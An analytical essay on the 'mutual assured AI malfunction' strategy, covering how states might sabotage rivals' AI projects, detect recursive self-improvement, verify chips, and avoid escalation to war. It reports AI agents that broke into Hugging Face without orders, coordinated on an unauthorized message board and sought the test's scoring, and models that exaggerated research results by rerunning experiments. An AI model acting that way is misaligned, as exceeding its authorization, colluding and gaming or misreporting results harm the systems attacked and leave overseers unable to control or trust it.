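AI that is good at hacking could make sabotage easier and more common. According to Lindsay, a cyberattack as complex as Stuxnet needed the resources of a powerful state. If AI systems can do much of that work, smaller states and perhaps criminal groups could also attack a frontier project. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone ordering them to, so companies that host AI models already have to worry about attacks by AI agents. Both reckless and careful builders would then have more potential saboteurs to fear, including some with no interest in AI safety.

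The same skills help the defender. A developer can use its own models to look for and fix weaknesses in its code, watch training for signs of tampering, and restore damaged systems. It can also use its newest model in these ways before anyone outside the company has access to that model. The project that rivals most want to sabotage may therefore be the best protected against hackers.

This advantage has limits. The defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Fixing a flaw can also take much longer than finding it, particularly in power and cooling equipment, which operators cannot easily switch off for an update. A rival could also steal the leader's model and use it to look for flaws the leader has missed. Secure software also does not protect buildings from missile strikes.

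If defenders gain the advantage, the quieter forms of sabotage would stop working, and states would have to choose between bombing a project and leaving it alone. If attackers gain it, every project could run slowly under constant interference, much as in the tabletop exercises. A state that trails in AI cannot know which will happen, but it can expect the leader's defenses to improve with each new model. That gives it a reason to sabotage early, before it can be sure that the project is dangerous.

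## Could a state tell that a rival's project had become dangerous?

A state could probably find its rival's largest AI sites, but it would struggle to tell when the work inside them had become dangerous. A satellite photo of a gigawatt data center looks the same whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design its next model.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect than a dangerous AI project would be. After the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from it on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not accept that the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw other intelligence that confirmed it. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any trace comparable to those particles.

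### Why a rival's progress is hard to see

Chips, data centers and computing power are the easiest things for spies to count, but Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, considers them unreliable measures of progress because a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. They might also miss a new design that let China leap ahead with the chips it already had.

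The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a mild example of how a rival's progress can surprise a state. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones but cost far less to develop, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms. The news shocked financial markets, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, only weeks earlier, so people were surprised partly because they had overlooked public evidence. Outsiders would have much less evidence about a secret project.

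Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to keep up. If a recursion sped up research tenfold, a report three months late would miss two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Arnold thinks a frightened government might then attack on poor evidence, because the rival could be too strong to stop by the time better evidence arrived. Each side would know the other was thinking this way.

Developers also spread their work over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. China can probably monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, since security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release models that anyone can download and test, but outsiders can't be sure that these are their best. Even so, a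 large intelligence agency could watch a dozen laboratories. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably quite visible now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change.

Spying can itself cause a crisis. If an agent copies a model to find out how dangerous it is, the agent has also stolen it, and the victim can't tell whether the purpose was assessment or theft. Both sides would tighten their security, and either might spread false information to make its own project look less advanced.

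Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. With or without MAIM, governments would certainly be frightened if they couldn't tell whether a rival's project was dangerous. But a government that has threatened to sabotage dangerous projects needs to know which ones they are.

### How many warnings would be false

Even a fairly accurate warning sign produces mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of suspect projects are truly dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show how the problem arises. For 1,000 suspect projects, the results would be:

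| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, about 30 percent, are correct. A government that struck on every warning would attack 95 harmless projects along with the 40 dangerous ones, and would miss 10 other dangerous ones. The world has far fewer than 1,000 frontier projects, but the expected proportions are the same for any number.

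The risk of a false alarm makes attacking much less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a state gained by attacking a dangerous project if the chance of war was below 20 percent. If the project has only a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, that limit falls to about 4.5 percent, because the state risks the same war for less than a third of the expected benefit.

Striking on warning might still deter dangerous projects, since they are eight times as likely as harmless ones to trigger a strike. But a large country has many harmless projects. If it runs 20 and each has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, it has an 88 percent chance of being struck at least once even if it never does anything dangerous, so it would have much less reason to avoid dangerous projects.

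Waiting for a second warning sign would reduce false alarms. If the second sign were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 77 percent of double warnings would be correct. But only 32 of the 50 dangerous projects would show both signs, and the state would lose time waiting. Real signs also tend not to be independent. A large chip purchase and a jump in electricity use often have the same innocent cause, so a government may learn little more from seeing both than from seeing one.

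The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of suspect projects are dangerous. If the share were 20 percent, two-thirds of single warnings would be correct. Governments have no past cases for estimating this share, so an already alarmed official could assume a high one and find almost any warning convincing.

### Is fully automated AI research a clear line?

MAIM's proponents give an intelligence recursion as their main example of a red line. Human researchers using AI as an aid would not cross it. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and be noticeable to rivals.

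AI's share of the work is growing gradually, which makes it hard for a state to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) collects recent measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives figures for Anthropic's programming.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
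|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new production code written by its model Claude | A few percent, February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

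None of these measures has an obvious level at which a rival should act. They are also uncertain, because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's 26 percent, and OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision, so even a score of 100 percent would not necessarily mean that a recursion had begun.

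Other evidence suggests that full automation has not arrived. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that designs its own successor is still in the future, though it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set research priorities and choose which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents still failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

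*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The better attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains after adjusting for training speed. Both models exaggerated their results, partly by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. A spy who obtained one of their write-ups might have reported a breakthrough that had not happened. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short of the human technique.

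Even people with inside access disagree about how close a company is to such a line. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

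In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the speedup just below two but called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgment with far less information.

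A state would not learn much from a company's public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

Electricity use might not reveal much either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total use of the chips in this work hardly changed. An observer measuring power would probably have missed the shift away from the company's most capable model, and a shift toward a dangerous project could be just as hard to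 see.

In MIRI's essay on MAIM, Abecassis compares this gradual advance to "salami slicing," in which an aggressor takes steps so small that none of them justifies a response. A developer may approach the line without intending to, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. The line might become clearer at the end, when a company removes people from the process. But a company could keep an employee to approve results that nobody really checks, and by then its rivals might have little time left to respond.

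### Can a vague line still deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use undefined words like "reasonable," and people still adjust their behavior to them. A state could begin with a vague warning about AI and clarify it in regular talks with its rival. However, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold.

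A vague line may hold back a cautious developer more than a precise one, because the developer can't safely go right up to it. But the cyberattack comparison is weaker than it looks, because a recursion could begin without any rival knowing, whereas everyone would notice if the American grid went down. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for reasons unrelated to nuclear threats. And unlike a court, which decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides, a state would judge its rival's AI project alone and on partial evidence.

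Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state can use early, mild responses to show a rival that it has crossed a limit. When most warnings are false, a state should begin with a step that would do little harm if the warning were wrong, such as privately demanding an explanation. How the rival responds may also provide new evidence.

But each exchange takes time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would allow several rounds of warnings. Abecassis notes that others think a recursion could happen too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Abecassis considers its start the latest possible moment to act. Nobody has observed a recursion, so there is little evidence for either forecast. A cautious government would want a red line that would still work if the faster forecast were right.

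### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections, so that rivals don't have to rely only on spies. Abecassis calls this reasoning circular. A threat tied to a red line works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line. The state can't tell without the inspections that the threat was supposed to produce.

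A state could get around this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or industries unrelated to AI, unless its rival admits inspectors. Abecassis thinks such a threat may be unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist this kind of blackmail. Even if the rival gave in, the state making the threat would have to examine whatever it was shown very carefully.

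A government needs weaker evidence to request an inspection than to launch a strike. A warning with a 30 percent chance of being correct is enough for a request, and the rival's response provides further evidence. If 80 percent of dangerous projects would refuse inspection but only 10 percent of harmless ones would, a refusal raises the chance that the project is dangerous from 30 to 77 percent. If half the harmless projects would refuse too, the chance rises only to about 41 percent.

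Harmless projects might well refuse inspection. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and a government that expects to be bombed, like Iran's, has reason to hide its equipment. Harsher threats could therefore make a refusal weaker evidence of danger. A state that wants an informative answer should make inspection safe for its rival to accept, for instance by promising not to use inspectors' findings to choose targets.

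### Drawing the line at chips

Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, at chip production or large clusters. These would be easier to monitor, because factories and clusters are easier to count than research results. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Finding a violation a few months late would also matter less if the developer had not yet trained anything dangerous.

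If the line were drawn early, such as at 100,000 chips, states would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed it, but crossing it would be much weaker evidence of danger. A country that gathers that many chips may only want to run chatbots or develop medicines. An early line would also delay the benefits of AI, which might include progress on safety. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

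Better algorithms would weaken both a red line based on chips and the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. Officials could lower the treaty's limits, but a state acting without a treaty would have to keep revising its red line and explaining each change to its rivals, which would make the line less clear.

### How inspectors could check

Verification could begin at the chip factories, because following a new chip from there is easier than finding it later. The steps below combine ideas from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues:

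1. Inspectors record each advanced chip as it leaves the factory.
2. A registry lists the chip's owner and location. Inspectors visit declared data centers to check the entries, or a mechanism on the chip reports where it is.
3. Cameras and guarded perimeters show whether anyone moves chips between visits.
4. Satellite images and electricity records help reveal sites that nobody has declared.
5. Inspectors at declared sites monitor how the chips are being used.
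6. If inspectors cannot rule out forbidden work, the owner switches the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

Older chips are a weak point, since inspectors would have to find those that companies bought before the registry existed. The fifth step is probably the hardest. The draft treaty suggests restricting the numerical precision of chips' calculations, which would help separate AI from other computing because AI usually needs less precise numbers than scientific simulations do.

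Inspectors could measure the computation in a large training run. But a recursion would also involve huge numbers of AI agents writing code and running experiments. The chips perform much the same calculations when agents write code for paying customers, so inspectors enforcing a ban on recursion would need to know what the agents were working on.

By late 2026, monitoring from outside was the best-tested part of this system, as Epoch AI's estimates of data center power show. The IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites is a precedent for continuous monitoring, but it uses cameras to check whether someone has moved uranium, and a camera cannot show what a chip is computing. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described research on location checks and AI-assisted inspections as "early yet promising." International inspectors have not yet used these methods to check a working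 AI data center, and the draft treaty provides for switching chips off because the available checks may not be good enough.

Even imperfect inspections could greatly reduce false alarms. In the example of 1,000 projects, suppose inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent and still caught 80 percent of the dangerous projects. Then 81 percent of warnings would be correct, up from 30 percent.

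METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing so far to an inspection of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. International inspectors could work in a similar way, publishing a verdict but not the evidence. But METR was left with significant uncertainty even with Anthropic's cooperation. China and the United States would also each have to trust a verdict on the other's companies without seeing the evidence.

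## Would the threat be believed, and could an attack stay limited?

The United States and China could each easily believe that the other would hack its AI projects. A threat to bomb those projects is much harder to believe, because the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even a small attack might grow into a war if the victim misjudged who had attacked, why, or what the attacker would do next.

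### Why a saboteur might hold back

A country building superintelligence can answer MAIM's threat of sabotage with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest reason to doubt that rivals would carry out the sabotage. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

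The review's phrase is "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks," which include attacks on civilians and infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to a narrow range of severe non-nuclear attacks. Neither document mentions AI data centers. A president would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a spoiled training run, but an attack on a power plant that also served a city would come closer to the threshold for a nuclear response. In either case, a cyberattack or conventional strike on China would be a more believable response.

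If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the American nuclear threat has helped protect the power grid, that threat should also discourage China from attacking the power plants that supply American AI projects.

China's stated policy is more restrained. Liang (2026) reports that a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 repeated the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, the promise means the United States could bomb a Chinese data center without provoking a nuclear response, though China could still retaliate in other ways. American planners may not want to rely on it. According to US intelligence, China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, and American officials believe China's warning system can alert commanders within three or four minutes of a launch. Those commanders might have to guess whether an incoming missile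 carried a nuclear warhead.

On paper, then, China has more reason than the United States to fear a nuclear response to sabotage. This imbalance is a problem for MAIM, which depends on both countries taking each other's threats seriously.

Both countries would also struggle to carry out a large attack. Mazarr argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. American officials believe that China has fielded a conventionally armed version of its DF-27 missile, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. From China, it could reach Alaska but not the huge data centers in Indiana and Wisconsin. MAIM's supporters could reply that a frontier project depends on only a few large sites, though China would have to keep attacking if the developer moved to new ones.

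The threat could also expire. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so its rivals would have to act early.

Threats of covert sabotage are easier to believe than threats of bombing. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, whereas bombing a rival's civilian AI sites is far outside accepted behavior. Even so, Americans might dismiss a serious Chinese warning, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action. China could make its next threat more believable by starting with a small attack, but that would also give the United States a reason to retaliate.

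### Would leaders risk nuclear war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and that it might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how much risk a frightened government will accept. According to President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. But Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, and everyone involved knew what a nuclear missile could do. A leader deciding whether to bomb a data center would have only a forecast of what the AI might become, and experts would disagree about that forecast.

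Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that a state can deter a rival from developing a technology that nobody can yet describe. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives several reasons:

- The state making the threat cannot say clearly what it forbids, or which signs would show that the rival was close to building it.
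- If everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threatened punishment may be large enough.
- A rival may build a powerful system and still fail to make good military use of it, so development alone may not be the danger.

Lonergan thinks states would find it easier to deter particular uses of military AI than its development. With hacking, great powers have largely failed to stop each other from developing malicious cyber tools, but have had more success in deterring specific attacks. By analogy, a threat against someone who uses AI to disable nuclear submarines would be more likely to work than a threat against someone who builds an AI that might one day be able to.

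That would not help much if a superintelligence could prevent retaliation once it existed, or if its developers lost control of it. Lonergan also allows that a rival might be influenced by threats against what AI depends on, such as data centers, energy and chips, which are the targets MAIM's supporters have in mind. But leaders would have to risk war long before they could be confident about what they were preventing.

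Neither government currently seems close to that view. Mazarr says American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition and don't foresee a moment of profound disadvantage. This makes an attack less likely for now, but it also means neither country has much reason to fear one.

### How fear could make both sides strike

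Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made RAND's case against MAIM shortly after the proposal appeared. They argued that a state might attack on poor intelligence, because it would be hard to know when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia," and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive."

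This last criticism reflects a disagreement about who would be the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja say the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone through superintelligence, and that sabotaging its project can be self-defense. They accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Wildeford and Delaney likewise say that training AI is a normal and legitimate activity today, and that firing missiles at data centers is unacceptable.

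If China bombed an American data center, it might think it was answering a bid for world domination. Americans would see an unprovoked attack on a company, and their president would be under great pressure to hit back. The United States would have the same trouble explaining an attack on China.

Each side might also attack mainly because it expected to be attacked. Schelling's example was a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

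A small example shows how this fear can spread. Suppose neither government knows how cautious the other is, and both believe the following invented figures:

| Kind of government | Chance that a rival is of this kind | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 20% | Always |
| Nervous | 20% | If it sees at least a 20% chance of being struck |
| Steady | 20% | If it sees at least a 40% chance of being struck |
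| Reluctant | 40% | If it sees at least a 60% chance of being struck |

Every government sees at least a 20 percent chance of being struck, because its rival may be aggressive. That is enough to make a nervous government strike, which raises the chance to 40 percent. At 40 percent, steady governments strike too, which raises it to 60 percent, and then reluctant governments also strike. Two reluctant governments would attack each other even though both would much rather have peace.

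If the aggressive share were 15 percent instead of 20, with the difference added to the reluctant group, nervous governments would hold back. Everyone else except the aggressive governments would then hold back too, and the chance of being struck would stay at 15 percent.

Real leaders do not reason this neatly, and they can talk to each other before acting. But the example shows why public threats are risky. A government that announces it is ready to sabotage AI projects may look more aggressive to its rival. And if both countries deliberately keep their data centers easy to attack, as MAIM recommends, each has more to lose by waiting, so it may take less fear to make either one strike.

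The country that is ahead may also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages as well as to deny them to others. A leading country that expected sabotage might try to disable its rival's hackers or missiles first.

Military AI could make all this worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. They also fear that automation would leave people less time to decide, and that a state losing ground might hand some nuclear decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this.

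### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 the United States nearly used force against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The incident shows how the armed forces can act on bad information about a nuclear power, though it did not involve a rival's AI project.

The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program through the Middle East during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced it with a large language model, according to the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing CNN's sources, write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that it circulated across the US military and immediately caused alarm. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the mistake shortly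 before the operation was due to begin, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

The title of Biddle's article exaggerates. Stopping a cargo ship would have caused a serious dispute, but the Americans would have found no weapons parts on board, and both governments could have ended the matter with an apology. The officials caught the error in time. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports a more measured warning from officials, who feared that mishaps with military AI could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations."

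A false report about an AI project would be harder to correct than one about a ship's cargo, which a boarding party can search and find harmless. After a missile strike on a data center, it would be hard to establish what its chips had been doing, and the attacking government would have a strong incentive to insist that it had been right.

### Who attacked, and did anyone order it?

The victim of a covert attack needs to know who was responsible before it can respond sensibly. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication methods.

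Anonymous sabotage may still be able to deter a developer, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a conflict is much less likely to stay limited if the victim retaliates against the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. If Russian hackers disrupted an American project and left evidence pointing to China, the United States might attack China for something it didn't do. Russia might welcome this if its two strongest rivals in AI then disabled each other's projects.

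In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, though no person had ordered the intrusion. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Biddle notes that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its software during internal testing.

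Hugging Face is based in the United States, so nobody treated the break-in as an act of war. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from a leading American developer's computers. They could have correctly traced the attack to OpenAI and still misjudged its purpose.

The American government would presumably have explained that the agents had acted on their own. China would have had good reason to doubt this, since a government hiding a deliberate attack would say the same thing. Even if China had believed the explanation, it might have been just as alarmed, because an American company would have admitted losing control of its agents. Such a loss of control is one of the two dangers that MAIM's supporters give as grounds for sabotage.

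Now that such an accident has happened, governments have more reason to consider that explanation before they retaliate. But an attacker can also more plausibly blame its own agents for an operation it ordered. To tell an accident from an attack, investigators would need the agents' instructions and records of what the agents did. METR was able to examine the agents' reasoning, and it published its findings in late August. In a crisis, China might have only days to decide how to respond, and OpenAI might refuse to show its records to Chinese officials.

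### From a spoiled training run to open war

The sequence below is invented, but it uses some of the actions on Delaney's list of what China might do to American AI projects. China is the attacker because the United States is ahead, but the roles could be reversed.

| What happens | How China could stop | How the United States could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese hackers quietly spoil an American training run that they believe will lead to a recursion | Ask for an explanation before attacking | Offer inspections before starting the run |
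| 2. The company discovers the tampering, moves the project to a better-protected site and continues | Say privately what it wants, and wait | Suspend the project while the governments talk |
| 3. China secretly pays American criminals to cut the new site's cables and power lines. A nearby hospital loses power and patients die | Admit responsibility privately and offer to limit its own AI | Prosecute the criminals and propose that both countries slow down |
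| 4. The United States openly disables several Chinese data centers by cyberattack and puts its Pacific forces on alert | Accept the loss without responding | Announce that its response is over, and lower the alert |
| 5. China expects worse to follow. It disables power plants that supply American AI sites, and moves forces toward Taiwan | Restore the power where it can and pull its forces back | Keep its forces away from Taiwan and agree to a truce |
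| 6. American and Chinese forces fire on each other | Accept a ceasefire | Accept a ceasefire |

This could happen even if neither government wants a war. After the first attack, the company protects its project, as any company would, but the Chinese see an American project becoming harder to stop. The United States attacks Chinese data centers partly to punish China and partly to keep it from catching up while American work is suspended. Those data centers may also serve the Chinese armed forces, which could see the strikes as the start of a wider attack.

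The third step matters most because it is the first in which people die. Until then, both governments can keep the dispute secret and settle it without looking weak. Once the public knows about it, American leaders have far less freedom to drop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends remote data centers with their own power supplies to reduce the risk of deaths, though sabotage could still harm workers at the site.

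Taiwan's chip factories give the United States and China another reason to fight, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American soil would seem less extreme to Chinese leaders. Delaney also lists killing leading AI researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear attacks. For example, China could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States, creating a pulse that could destroy electronics across the country. Delaney considers such actions far less likely than cyberattacks.

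The best chance to end the sequence is probably at the second or third step, when the United States knows that China is serious and neither side has attacked openly. China could offer to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Delaney suggests that the American government could attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns, so that it would not appear to have given in. Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis in a similar way. He secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the public thought for years that the Soviet Union had simply backed down.

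### Do the replies answer the objection?

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI program, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* also lists preventive war among the risks of the race.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to race and expects China to accept the result, but a weaker one to anyone who wants to avoid both the race and the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race, while Mazarr compares it with a policy in which the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience, drawing on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear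 standoff more stable.

Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of MAD, under which neither side gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side prepares to attack first and both agree to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja openly describe MAIM as preemption, but that does not remove the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to start seeing the building of superintelligence as a hostile act and sabotage as a reasonable response. The builder would then be less surprised by an attack and perhaps less likely to retaliate, but only if both governments accepted this view before a crisis and agreed on which projects were hostile. If the United States and China each considered only the other's projects hostile, each could use the new norm as an excuse to attack.

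The escalation ladder is a more practical reply, because it gives governments several chances to stop. The hypothetical sequence has five decisions between the first sabotage and open war. If the two governments had an even chance of stopping at each one, about 3 percent of such disputes would end in war. With only a one in five chance each time, about 33 percent would. The chance of stopping would probably fall as the dispute went on, because leaders who have already lost people or prestige may find each later step harder to refuse.

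Even the lower figure, a 3 percent risk of war per dispute, would add up to roughly a one in four chance over ten separate disputes. MAIM's supporters hope to need the standoff for only some years, but AI companies start many training runs in that time.

The escalation ladder also helps only if people have time to use it. Lonergan warns that AI can carry out attacks too quickly for the attacker to call them off, which makes it harder to promise a rival that it won't be attacked if it complies. Two governments might agree to pause after the first cyberattack and find that their automated systems had already launched several more.

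Governments could reduce this risk by requiring human approval for every attack on an AI project, and by agreeing in advance how to report an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Mazarr also proposes that the United States invest in finding out who is behind AI attacks. These measures would be useful with or without MAIM. Unlike a threat to bomb data centers, they would work best if both countries adopted them.

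Mazarr's alternative depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly faces defeat. A promise not to attack would be easy to keep under those conditions. But if a rival's recursive self-improvement began to produce rapid advances, a government that had made the promise would have the same fears as any other, and the rival would have reason to doubt that the promise would last.

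## Would such an attack be lawful, and has any government adopted the policy?

Bombing a data center in peacetime because it might later produce a dangerous AI would almost certainly be illegal without UN Security Council approval. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly adopted a policy of attacking AI projects, though either could have secret plans.

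### When states may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's AI project could therefore break the rule even if it never attacked.

The ban has three exceptions. A state may consent to the use of force on its own territory, and the Security Council may authorize force. Article 51 lets a state defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs.

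Most lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Under this test, the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation," and the response must be proportionate.

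*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes two current readings of imminence. The first requires that the attack be about to happen, while the second requires only that the defender have a last window of opportunity to prevent it. The United States and Israel seemed to rely on the second reading when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but experts disagreed about whether the facts supported it.

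Some lawyers reject both readings. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that preemptive strikes always need Security Council authorization. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, accepts action against an attack that is clearly approaching, but thinks a right to strike at a rival's future capabilities would make self-defense almost the same as preventive war.

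### Applying the rules to a data center

If American intelligence concluded that a Chinese data center would begin an intelligence recursion in four months, the *Caroline* test would not permit a strike, because four months leaves time for other measures. The last-window reading would give the attacker a stronger case, since MAIM's supporters argue that a rival may be unable to act once a recursion is under way.

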